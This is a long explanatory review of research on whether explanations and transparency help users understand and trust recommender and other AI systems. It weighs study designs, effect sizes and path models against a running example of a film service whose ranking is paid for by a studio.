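Wang's second experiment tested whether explanations help everyone. It used a news recommender and an online sample of Dutch people, with quotas to make the sample resemble the population. One group read a joint text explanation and the other read none. On average, the explanation again raised both perceived and objective understanding.

The effect of the explanation differed greatly between users. Wang measured participants' AI competence, which consists of knowledge of how such systems work, practical skill in recognising and influencing them, and attitudes towards AI. People with more competence learned more from the explanation, and some of them also came to trust the system more. People with less competence generally showed no comparable gain in understanding, and their trust hardly changed. The more competent users also understood the system better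 without an explanation.

An exploratory analysis suggested that the explanation first improved people's knowledge of the system, which then made them feel they understood it, which raised their trust. This order is plausible but needs to be tested in a new study. Across both experiments, objective understanding improved more consistently than perceived understanding. Some users had apparently learned more than they realised, the reverse of the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described.

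Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence divide*, surveyed 1,088 Dutch people over 16 and identified five groups with different levels of AI competence. The most vulnerable groups knew little about AI and had few of the skills to deal with it. They were typically older and less educated, and did less to protect their privacy.

Wang therefore warns that giving everyone the same explanation may widen the gap. Suppose experienced users score 6 out of 10 on a test of how the film service works, and 8 after reading an explanation, while inexperienced users score 4 both times. The gap doubles from two points to four, although nobody knows less. Withholding the explanation would prevent this only by stopping experienced users from learning more, so the risk Wang describes is a reason to write better explanations rather than to drop them.

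In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the 47 participants with at least a master's degree and the 81 with less education gained about equally in perceived understanding and trust. This seems to conflict with the gap that Wang found, but a degree is not the same as AI competence. Self-ratings could also hide such a gap, because a reader who misunderstands an explanation can feel as well informed as one who follows it.

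Few earlier studies could have detected such a gap. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 124 papers on explanations in recommender systems, containing 158 user studies, and concluded that the participants mostly came from particular groups that do not necessarily represent the people who use these systems. Several of the experiments here have the same problem. Kulesza and colleagues' participants were 19 to 34 years old, Radensky and colleagues studied computer scientists, and almost three quarters of Waterschoot and colleagues' participants were 35 or younger. If explanations help competent users most, studies of young or technically trained people tend to overstate what the general public learns from them.

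One remedy Wang suggests is a layered explanation, which starts with a short message and offers more detail to anyone who wants it. At the film service, the top layer could read "Film B is first because its studio paid." A tap would open the general rule about promotion, and another would show the weights and tonight's inputs. Newcomers would not have to read a formula, but anyone could still check the ranking.

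There is some evidence that people like having the choice. Waterschoot and colleagues report that Guesmi and colleagues tested explanations with varying levels of detail, and that the more advanced ones did best on perceived transparency and trust. Wang's experiments did not include layers, so they cannot show whether layers help the people who gained nothing from a uniform text. Optional detail could easily favour the people who need it least, since a user who doesn't know that studios can pay has little reason to open a page about ranking. The fact that decided the recommendation therefore belongs in the top layer, because almost nobody would see a payment disclosed in the third.

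Wang also proposes explanations that adapt to each user's competence. The service would have to estimate that competence, and asking users is unreliable because people often misjudge their own skills. If it guessed too low, someone who could have followed the full explanation would get a simplified one. Wang does not expect either design to close the gap without education in how AI systems work, because even a well-written explanation requires background knowledge that some users lack.

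## Do explanations make people trust recommendations more?

On average, people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable, but the difference varies widely and some well-known experiments found none. In 2025, Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them. The studies covered a wide mix of topics, so the figure applies to AI systems in general rather than to recommenders specifically.

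### What a correlation of 0.196 means

Correlations range from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The correlation between explainability and trust is 0.196, so they share 0.196² = 0.038, or about 4 per cent, of their variation. The other 96 per cent of the variation in trust is related to other things, such as how well the system works, how trusting the person is in general, and measurement error. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate and conclude that explainability is not the main factor in trust.

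An effect of this size could matter to a provider, even though four per cent sounds negligible. Suppose the film service shows explanations to a random half of its subscribers, and having an explanation correlates with trust at 0.196. Average trust in that half would then be about 0.4 standard deviations higher than in the other half. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average.) If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random subscriber from the half with explanations would be more trusting than a random subscriber from the other half about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 if there were no effect.

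The narrow confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average correlation, so the next study's result could easily fall outside it. Atf and Lewis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from study to study and estimates the average. They report an I² of 78.3 per cent, meaning that more than three quarters of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. They also estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095, so about 95 per cent of true correlations should lie between 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability might therefore have almost nothing to do with trust in one setting and account for 14 per cent of the variation in trust in another.

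The average may also be too high. Studies that show an effect are easier to publish, so a review of published work can miss many that found none. A common check is a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on the low side suggests that some are missing. Atf and Lewis judged their plot by eye, which is a weak check, especially here, because real differences between studies can also make a funnel plot lopsided.

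The choice of studies raises further doubts. Atf and Lewis cut 1,305 records down to 90, of which 30 measured trust through interviews or observation. Interviews don't normally produce a correlation, so putting such studies on the same scale as questionnaires takes a good deal of judgement. A small positive relationship is more believable than the third decimal place of the correlation, and a later passage gives a different figure, 0.194.

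A correlation also doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of AI advice on planning nurses' shifts, found a correlation of 0.71 between trust and perceived explainability, far above the pooled figure. But adding explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions. People who like a system may rate it highly on both trust and explainability.

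Trust can also affect how much people use explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system used its explanations slightly more often (correlation 0.26). Those who trusted it less tended to look at the underlying evidence instead. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

### Different kinds of trust

Studies disagree partly because they do not measure the same thing. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Twelve of them gave no definition of trust, and the other 21 took theirs from nine sources. In 24 of the 33 studies, the researchers relied entirely on what participants said about their own trust.

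Twenty of the 33 studies dealt with explainability, and their results were mixed. Some found that explanations increased trust, particularly when people had to judge images and the system highlighted the regions that had influenced it. Others found no improvement, or found that explanations slowed people down. In health care, too, explanations can increase or decrease trust, according to a review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*.

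An early experiment with a shopping adviser had already shown why a single trust score can hide a lot. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, studied a system that asked shoppers about their needs and then recommended a digital camera. They divided trust into beliefs about the adviser's competence, its benevolence (whether it acts in the shopper's interest) and its integrity. They then compared three types of explanation:

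| Type | What the adviser explained | Beliefs that rose |
|---|---|---|
| How | The reasoning that led from the shopper's needs to a camera | Competence and benevolence |
| Why | The purpose of its questions, and how the recommendation served the shopper | Benevolence |
| Trade-off | What the shopper gives up for a feature, such as paying more for a longer zoom | Integrity |

These gains came from shoppers' use of the explanations. *Recommendation agents for electronic commerce* describes the gains as increases in "initial" trusting beliefs, which are first impressions formed before a shopper has owned the camera and learned whether the advice was good.

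The film service's line "Because you like thrillers" resembles a why explanation, since it presents the recommendation as serving the subscriber. If Wang and Benbasat's result carries over to films, the line would strengthen the belief that the service acts in the subscriber's interest, which is the belief the studio's payment gives the subscriber most reason to doubt. A how explanation that mentioned the payment might well weaken that belief. How explanations raised benevolence beliefs in the camera experiment, but the reasoning there was based on the shopper's own needs.

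### Accepting a recommendation without trusting the system more

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust*, tested a system that recommended artworks from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Participants rated artworks from one to three stars, and the system recommended others that shared properties such as artist, period or theme. Each person then chose six works for a short presentation about their taste in art.

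One group saw only the recommendations. A second group could click on "why?" under each work to see which properties it shared with works they had rated highly. This "why" is closer to Wang and Benbasat's "how", because it shows the criteria the system used. A third group saw how sure the system was, as a percentage, that they would like each work.

People with the "why" link accepted more recommendations. They included a median of two recommended works among the six, compared with one in the group without explanations. Their median trust was also higher, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2, but this difference was not statistically significant. Showing the percentage had no significant effect on either measure, and median trust in the group that saw it was 3.8.

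Cramer and colleagues also offered participants an imaginary free print from a part of the collection they had not seen. Participants could let the system suggest three works or spend two minutes looking through a catalogue. Ten of the 19 people who had received explanations chose the system, as did 11 of the 22 who had not. The explanations had evidently helped people see the appeal of particular paintings without making them more willing to rely on the system for the next choice.

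The experiment was too small to establish that transparency does not increase trust, though it is often cited as evidence of this. The medians differed by 0.5 and the standard deviation of the trust scores was 1.06, so the gap was nearly half a standard deviation, slightly more than the 0.4 that Atf and Lewis's average implies. With about 20 people in each group and the one-sided test that Cramer and colleagues used, an experiment would detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 80 people per group. Many small experiments will therefore report "no effect" even if explanations have the average effect in every one of them.

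The researchers also left 22 of their 82 participants out of the statistical analysis. Some had received no recommendations or had not noticed them, and others had technical problems. But the researchers also excluded people in the second group who never used the "why" link. Those who remained in that group had chosen to look at an explanation, and may have been more interested in the recommendations to begin with. This weakens the finding about acceptance, because no similar exclusion removed less curious people from the group without explanations.

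### When the result is a disappointment

People may pay attention to an explanation mainly when something has gone wrong. *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, a 2005 dissertation by Weiquan Wang (not the Wang who wrote the 2026 film experiment), covers the same types of explanation as the camera experiment. It also analyses shoppers' written accounts of their trust in an adviser. One of the things that built or inhibited trust was whether the adviser confirmed the shopper's expectations.

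Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested the role of expectations with grades instead of recommendations. In an online course, 103 learners graded their own essays, which other learners also graded. An algorithm then adjusted the peer grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three groups. The first saw only the final grade, the second also read how the algorithm had adjusted it, and the third saw all of this plus the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

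Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if their own grade was more than two points above the one they received. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows:

| What the learner saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

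Among learners who saw only their grade, those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system much less than the others. Explaining the grading procedure eliminated this difference, but showing the individual peer grades brought it back. Trust did not vary significantly with transparency among learners who got about the grade they expected. Transparency also had no significant effect across all learners together, so the overall averages hide its effect on disappointed learners.

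Kizilcec suggests that the extra data may have confused people, since learners said they understood the system better when they saw only the procedure. The peer grades may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. Either account is plausible, but the groups were small, averaging 17 people per cell of the table. The trust score also combined ratings of the system's fairness and accuracy, trust in the other graders, and the learner's own understanding. A clearer explanation could therefore raise the score partly by making people feel they understood the system.

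This does not show that a medium amount of information is always best. The explanation of the procedure told learners that the algorithm corrected for unfair graders, and Kizilcec thinks this appeal to fairness may have been necessary. An honest explanation of the film service's procedure could not appeal to fairness in this way, because it would have to mention the studios' payments.

### Newer experiments and their size

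Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 mostly report that explanations increase trust, though by very different amounts. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports the largest gain, using a simulated loan system. On a five-point scale, mean trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with contextual detail, and 4.22 when people could question the system.

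The study had only 15 participants, an average of fewer than four in each of the four conditions. Sunny reports that a power analysis showed this was enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but detecting one across four groups would require well over 100 people. The paper also describes its method inconsistently. It gives the number of loan cases as five in one place and 15 per system in another, and says the five-point trust scale runs from 1 to 7. Sunny calls the results preliminary and exploratory, and they are best treated as a reason to test interactive explanations properly.

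Dividing each difference by the spread of the ratings makes this result comparable with others. The table includes an earlier experiment from Yu, Li and Fan's *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity* (2023) and one type of explanation from *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025).

| Study | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation | Difference in standard deviations |
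|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, interactive explanations | 2.98 | 4.22 | 1.8 |
| Yu and colleagues | 3.97 | 5.48 | 1.2 |
| Cramer and colleagues (medians) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| *Explanation format does not matter*, rules | 56.4 | 59.9 | 0.4 |

Sunny's difference is more than four times the 0.4 implied by the pooled correlation. With so few participants, one or two unusually trusting people could account for much of the difference.

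Yu and colleagues' sample of 375 was large enough, but the participants only read about a drinks company whose AI system forecast weekly sales. Some read just the forecast, while others also read how the system had arrived at it. Nobody used the system or risked anything by depending on it. Participants in such an experiment have little else to base their trust on, so a few sentences of explanation can make a large difference. A sales manager who used the system daily would soon have months of forecasts to compare with actual sales.

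*Explanation format does not matter* tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Total scores on a trust questionnaire rose significantly whether the explanation used rules, pictures or ordinary language. The gain for rules was close to the pooled average. However, the researchers measured these gains by comparing a baseline phase with a later phase that included the explanation. Participants also rated the system as more familiar in the later phase, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

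The 2026 study *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* asked participants whether explanations had increased their trust in a model's predictions. Average agreement was 0.40 on a scale from −2 to 2, where zero is neutral. Agreement was highest, at 0.54, for explanations that showed how much each factor had contributed, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. These figures are modest, and people can easily guess which answer researchers hope for when asked such a question. They may also misjudge what changed their minds.

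### Trust and the feeling of understanding

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, where a language model wrote text to accompany charts, almost all of the increase in trust was associated with an increase in perceived understanding. The gain in trust through perceived understanding was 0.239, while the remaining gain, 0.016, was indistinguishable from zero. Trust rose by about 0.68 points for each additional point of perceived understanding.

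This fits the idea that explanations increase trust by making people feel they know how a system works. The analysis cannot prove it, because both measures are self-ratings by the same people, and trusting the text may have made them feel they understood the charts. Cramer and colleagues found a similar link between perceived understanding and trust. But among the 21 participants whose knowledge they checked, the correlation between perceived and actual understanding was practically zero (0.005). Trust based on feeling that one understands a system can therefore grow without any real knowledge of it.

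An explanation may raise trust even if it has little content. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* refers to research on "placebic" explanations, which raise trust because they look like a reason, whatever they contain. Four participants in the scheduling study explicitly linked the explanations to higher trust or more willingness to act on the advice, although acceptance did not change measurably. A subscriber might likewise trust a recommendation more if it came with the line "Recommended for you based on our advanced analysis", which gives no information about the ranking.

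But people notice when an explanation conflicts with what they see. Sunny's *Trust in Transparency* (2025) reports interviews with seven people, recruited from the author's neighbourhood and friends, who submitted several loan applications with varied details to an AI system. One complained, "The explanation didn't reflect what the system actually did." Others valued consistent decisions, and one asked whether they could ask the system questions. They could compare the explanations with a series of decisions, which a subscriber who sees one ranking a night cannot easily do. Presentation also affects trust, as illustrations cancelled the gain in Wang's film experiment.

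### People who do not need the reasoning

Some users say they hardly consider the system's reasoning when they decide whether to trust it. Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, interviewed 21 users of health apps such as Apple Health, Headspace and Flo. Several said that a recommendation had to seem reasonable, but that they did not need to know the rationale behind it. One said "I would not care about the exact reasoning" as long as the recommendations did not seem ridiculous. Some pointed out that people cannot always explain their own intuitions, and were willing to accept the same from AI.

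This suggests one reason why the average effect of explanations is small. If the advice is to go for a walk or get more sleep, users can judge for themselves whether it makes sense, and explaining the algorithm adds little. Participants said that a doctor's recommendation or approval by the US Food and Drug Administration would increase their trust. Some expected large technology companies to protect personal data better, while others distrusted these companies because they profit from it.

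The sample and the timing of the interviews limit how far these views apply. Participants were aged 20 to 36 and responded to a notice on a Stanford University web page. The interviews took place in August and September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so their experience of AI was very different from most users' today. A recommendation can also seem reasonable for the wrong reason, as film B does to someone who likes thrillers.

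Several participants who were content not to know how an app reached its decisions still wanted to know which personal data it used. Many participants also asked whether the company would sell or share those data. In Glikson and Woolley's terms, they cared more about some of the operating rules than about the internal logic. Most explanation experiments vary only the account of how or why a system produced its output, so they would not detect any change in trust when people learn what happens to their data.

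## Do transparency and explanations build trust in different ways?

Good explanations build trust partly by making a system seem more transparent. The quality of a system's recommendations can also make it seem transparent. In experiments that varied explanations and transparency separately, explaining a decision raised trust more consistently than disclosing the algorithm did.

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires in which users rate a system's explanations, its transparency and their trust in it. Researchers then fit a path model to the answers.

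### How to read a path model

A path model is a diagram of arrows between the things researchers have measured. Each arrow has a number, usually a standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.4 from explanation quality to transparency means that users who rate the explanations one standard deviation higher tend to rate transparency 0.4 standard deviations higher, provided they are alike on everything else with an arrow to transparency. If the arrow from transparency to trust has a coefficient of 0.2, the indirect link between explanation quality and trust is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

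The researchers choose the direction of the arrows in their model, and a survey taken at one moment cannot confirm that choice. A model in which good explanations lead to trust could fit the answers equally well if trust led subscribers to judge the explanations more kindly, or if a run of good films had raised both their trust and their opinion of the explanations.

Experiments can separate these cases because the researcher decides what each participant receives. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), an automatically compiled database of findings from more than 31,000 papers, suggests that experiments link transparency to trust less consistently than other studies do. Of 103 findings from studies without experimental control, 94 report that more transparency goes with more trust. Of 14 findings from controlled experiments, eight report an increase in trust and six report no effect. However,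 fourteen is a small number, and small experiments often miss real effects.

### Four parts of perceived transparency

Many studies of recommender systems measure perceived transparency with a single statement. In *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users’ Perception of Transparency*, Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2022) set out to replace it with a fuller questionnaire. They asked six people to explain and sketch how recommender systems work, then drew on these people's uncertainties and earlier research to write 92 candidate statements, which they cut to 34.

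Next, 171 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each opened a service where they already had an account: Amazon, Spotify, Netflix, Tripadvisor or Booking. They browsed, picked something they would really buy or consume, and rated the statements from 1 to 5. They also rated the service's explanations, the accuracy of its recommendations and their trust in it.

The analysis left 13 statements in four factors. A factor is a group of statements that people tend to answer alike.

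| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | "I understood what data was used by the system to infer my preferences." |
| Functionality | 5 | "The system provided information about how my preferences were inferred." |
| Output | 3 | "I understood why the items were recommended to me." |
| Interaction | 2 | "I know what needs to be changed in order to get better recommendations." |

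Input and functionality mostly concern a system's operating rules, while output concerns why particular items appeared. All four measure perceived understanding only.

### Good explanations and good recommendations

Hellmann and colleagues then tested what predicted each factor. The table gives the direct coefficients, and a dash means they reported no significant direct path.

| Predictor | Input | Functionality | Output | Interaction |
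|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality | 0.209 | 0.416 | – | – |
| Recommendation accuracy | – | – | 0.454 | – |
| Quality of interaction | – | – | 0.311 | – |
| Perceived control | 0.200 | 0.261 | – | 0.293 |

Explanations were most strongly linked to functionality, with a direct link of 0.416. People who rated the explanations highly also felt more in control of the system (0.341), and people who felt more in control rated functionality higher (0.261). This indirect link adds 0.341 × 0.261 = 0.089, for a total of about 0.51.

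Explanations had no detectable effect on output, even though this factor covers users' understanding of why the system recommended something. People who rated the explanations highly did tend to feel that they understood the recommendations (correlation 0.382), but they also tended to find the recommendations accurate. After the model accounted for accuracy and users' chances to express their preferences, explanations made no further difference.

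A good recommendation can therefore make a system seem understandable. A subscriber who loves thrillers and enjoys film B will agree that they understood why the service recommended it, even though they don't know about the studio's payment. If the service recommends a musical, the same subscriber may find the choice baffling, even with an excellent explanation.

The wording of the questionnaire probably exaggerates both findings. One of the three output statements is "I can tell how well the recommendations match my preferences", which is close to a question about accuracy. Four of the five functionality statements begin "The system provided information", and any explanation provides information. The services in the study also gave only limited explanations, as Hellmann and colleagues point out, so more informative ones might well have improved people's understanding of the output.

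### What each part has to do with trust

The parts of transparency also related to trust in different ways. Like Wang and Benbasat with their camera adviser, Hellmann and colleagues measured beliefs about the system's benevolence and competence. They also measured willingness to follow its advice.

| Part of transparency | Benevolence | Competence | Following advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 0.248 | 0.188 | – |
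| Output | – | 0.194 | 0.268 |
| Input | – | – | −0.144 |
| Interaction | – | – | – |

People who felt they knew how the system worked were more likely to think it acted in their interest and was competent. Those who felt they understood why it recommended particular items were more willing to follow its advice. Interaction had no detectable effect on any of these three outcomes.

Multiplying the coefficients along the arrows gives a rough comparison of explanations with accurate recommendations. Explanation quality is linked to benevolence through functionality (0.416 × 0.248 = 0.10), and accuracy is linked to willingness to follow advice through output (0.454 × 0.268 = 0.12). These associations are small and similar in size, but they involve different kinds of trust. If the model has the direction of cause and effect right, explaining the film service better would mainly improve subscribers'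 opinion of its motives, while recommending better films would make them more willing to watch what it suggests.

The benevolence result may not be specific to benevolence. Ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.813, so participants barely distinguished a system that means well from one that is honest.

The negative coefficient for input has attracted interest because it suggests that transparency can backfire. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that people may have had too much information or worried about their privacy. But the simple correlation between understanding the input and willingness to follow advice was positive, at 0.160, so people who better understood what data the service used were not, on the whole, less willing to follow its advice. The relationship turned negative only when the model compared people who were alike on other predictors, such as how well they understood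 the output. Because the sign changed with the other predictors, and the sample was only 171, the negative result needs confirmation before anyone builds on it.

Some interview evidence supports the privacy explanation. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants tried a prototype that disclosed more about its workings and gave users more control. They rated its transparency 4.63 on average, compared with 2.95 for existing recommender systems. Yet some became more worried about privacy once they saw how much platforms knew about them. Others called transparency "a minimum requirement rather than a guarantee of trust". Four said transparency became powerful when they could act on what they had learned.

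### Later uses of the questionnaire

Hellmann and colleagues call their questionnaire a first version, and it needs an independent test. They used the same 171 people to discover the factors, confirm them and fit the path model, so chance patterns in that sample could have influenced all three results. They also did not compare the five services. If Spotify, for example, gave better explanations and users trusted it more for unrelated reasons, that difference between services would look like an effect of explanations.

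Later researchers have used the questionnaire without settling this. *What Did I Say Again?* (2024), a study of a digital assistant that recommends laptops, adapted only one statement from it. Ain and colleagues used 12 of the statements with 54 users of CourseMapper, the system that recommends videos and articles to students, but combined them into one transparency score.

In their study, each participant saw the same explanatory information as text and as graphics. Transparency ratings hardly differed, at 3.85 for text and 3.94 for graphics on a five-point scale. Trust was significantly higher with graphics, at 5.64 compared with 5.28 on a seven-point scale. The way a system presents an explanation can therefore change trust without making the system seem more transparent. Most participants preferred the graphics and found them quicker to take in, which may have been enough to improve their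 opinion of the system.

A stronger test would change how transparent a system is and check whether the scores that should change do. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports such a test by the developers of a scale for robots. They varied three features related to transparency and randomly assigned participants to one of the eight resulting combinations.

### Understanding as a shared route

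Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, measured explainability (the system explains its outputs) and transparency (its processes and criteria are visible) as separate predictors of trust. Rehman uses "cognitive transparency" to mean how understandable users find a system's reasoning. In May and June 2026, 342 people in South Korea, most in their twenties, each rated an AI system of their choice.

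Explainability (0.349) and transparency (0.297) were both associated with users' sense of understanding the system, which was in turn associated with trust (0.388). Multiplying the associations along each path gives indirect associations with trust of 0.135 for explainability and 0.115 for transparency, which are practically the same.

Rehman's model could not have shown that transparency and explainability build trust in different ways, because it allows both to affect trust only through understanding. If visible processes reassured people who did not understand them, the model would not have captured that effect.

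Perceived accuracy was more strongly associated with trust (0.492) than understanding was. Rehman's model doesn't include an effect of perceived accuracy on understanding, although Hellmann and colleagues' results suggest there may be one. The two correlated at 0.393 in Rehman's data, so some of the apparent effect of understanding in the model could come from users' satisfaction with the answers.

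The link between explainability and understanding was also stronger for users who knew more about AI. The association was 0.541 for users one standard deviation above average in AI literacy and 0.156 for those one standard deviation below, which fits Wang's finding that competent users learn more from an explanation. Rehman also extended the chain to reliance, but the association between explainability and reliance over the whole chain was only 0.051. Participants rated their own reliance and how well their trust matched the system's performance.

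An experiment also suggests that explanations can build trust without making people feel they understand the system better. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, explanations raised overall trust and perceived competence, but not ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was.

In *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, Shin (2021) studies news recommendation and distinguishes explanations from causability, the extent to which people can understand them. Explanations of why the system recommended certain articles generated trust, while causability gave users "emotional confidence". In Shin's model, causability comes first, because what people can understand determines which properties of an explanation matter.

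Shin's distinction helps explain why Rehman found such a weak link among people with little AI literacy, who may have noticed an explanation without being able to use it. However, Shin treats transparency as a result of understandable explanations, so the distinction does not separate explanations from transparency.

### Effectiveness and discomfort

Transparency might also raise and lower trust at the same time. Yu and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, asked 235 people with work experience to imagine working in a car company's team where an AI system assigned the tasks. One group read only the system's decision, while the other also read the reasons for it and how the system had reached it.

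Yu and Li expected the additional information to make the system seem more effective, and so more trustworthy. They also expected it to make the system seem more like a human, which could unsettle employees who feared for their own role. Their results fit both ideas. These coefficients are in points on a seven-point scale, not standard deviations:

| Route from the additional information to trust | Calculation | Effect on trust |
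|---|---|---|
| Seems more transparent, then more effective | 0.544 × 0.277 × 0.734 | +0.11 |
| Seems more transparent, then causes discomfort | 0.544 × 0.184 × (−0.146) | −0.01 |
| Seems more transparent, with no further step | 0.544 × 0.203 | +0.11 |
| Any other route | | −0.12 |
| **Total** | | **+0.09** |

The total effect was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.229 to 0.401). Discomfort contributed little to this result, because the effect through discomfort was only about an eighth as strong as the effect through effectiveness. The effect through effectiveness was offset mostly by the remaining effect of −0.12, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

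Random assignment supports only the first step of each route, from the additional information to perceived transparency. The later steps have the same weakness as any survey result, because participants reported effectiveness, discomfort and trust in the same questionnaire. The wording overlaps here too, since one trust statement is "I would feel comfortable relying on AI system", and a person who has just reported discomfort is unlikely to agree with it.

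The follow-up experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which an AI system forecast a drinks company's sales, is some evidence against the discomfort route. An account of the decision process slightly reduced how much employees saw the system as a threat, from an average of 2.92 to 2.65, and increased their sense that they could gain from it, from 4.80 to 5.34. However, threat is not the same as discomfort, and people may be less bothered by a system that forecasts sales than by one that assigns their work.

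The additional text raised perceived transparency by about half a point in the car company experiment, but by almost four points, from 2.01 to 5.94, in the later sales experiment. This difference could explain why only the later experiment found a clear overall gain in trust. Researchers who find that transparency has no effect on trust should first check whether participants noticed the transparency.

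### Do people answer both questions alike?

Standard statistical checks suggest that people distinguish explanations from transparency, though not sharply. In Rehman's survey, explainability and transparency correlated at 0.584. A stricter measure compares how closely answers agree across two concepts with how closely they agree within each. A value near 1 would mean that people treated the concepts as the same. Rehman's figure was 0.671, below the 0.85 that researchers usually set as the limit.

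Hellmann and colleagues found the same correlation, 0.584, between explanation quality and transparency of functionality. The two therefore share 34 per cent of their variation (0.584 squared). Each factor accounts for more than half of the variation in the statements that measure it, which is more than the two share, so they pass the usual test of being separate.

But functionality correlated more strongly with explanation quality than with any other part of transparency (0.394 to 0.485). Based on people's answers, functionality belongs with explanations at least as much as with the other transparency factors in the questionnaire. Output is more distinct from explanation quality, with a correlation of 0.382.

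Some of the overlap comes from researchers' choice of words. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), by Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, measures explanation quality partly by whether the explanation makes the recommendation process clear, which other researchers would count as transparency. Manderlier and colleagues asked people whether "the explanation" helped them understand why the system had recommended a film, and whether they trusted the system more "thanks to the explanation". Both items mention the explanation, so anyone who liked its text has a reason to agree with them.

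People's general impression of a system can also affect every rating they give it. In Ain and colleagues' study, people who described themselves as intuitive decision-makers gave higher ratings for control, transparency, trust and satisfaction. Hellmann and colleagues also found that intuitive decision-makers rated functionality and interaction higher. These people may get more from the same screen, or they may just rate more generously. Tests of what people know, like those in the restaurant experiment by Waterschoot and colleagues, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

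The concepts are therefore distinct enough to measure separately, but a path coefficient between them partly reflects similar questions and respondents' similar moods when answering them. This matters most for the coefficient of 0.416 between explanation quality and functionality, because their questions are the most alike.

### Experiments that vary both

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what people receive. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen divided transparency into access to the algorithm and explanation of the decision, and tested both. Access resembles the version of the film service that publishes only its formula, and explanation resembles a version that tells subscribers what decided tonight's ranking.

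Participants read about either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the decision affected trust more than giving access to the algorithm did, and some of the effect extended to the human official involved. But the effects were not robust across the two situations, and Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone is not enough to foster citizens' trust.

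*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again increased trust, but this time access mattered as well, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

Access to an algorithm may build trust even if nobody reads it, because an agency that opens its system to inspection appears to have nothing to hide. An explanation gives the person something to check against their own case. These would be different ways of building trust, but the experiments establish only that the effects differ in size, not why.

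Both studies also concern decisions by public authorities, so their results may not carry over to film recommendations, which cost little to ignore.

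## Does transparency help people trust a system only when it is right?

Transparency helps people accept good advice more than it helps them reject bad advice. In several experiments, people who saw more of a system's reasoning accepted more of its correct recommendations but caught no more of its mistakes, and sometimes fewer. They did better when they could check the answer itself.

### Counting good and bad decisions

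Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. Each is for one of two options, so a user who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. The table compares a user who accepts everything, a selective user who rejects 15 of the 20 errors along with 5 correct recommendations, and a user who accepts half at random.

| | Accepts everything | Selective | Accepts half at random |
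|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **90%** | **50%** |
| Overreliance: wrong ones accepted | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Underreliance: correct ones rejected | 0 of 80 (0%) | 5 of 80 (6%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

If both users trusted the system enough to accept all its outputs, the random user's accuracy would rise from 50 to 80 per cent, while the selective user's would fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

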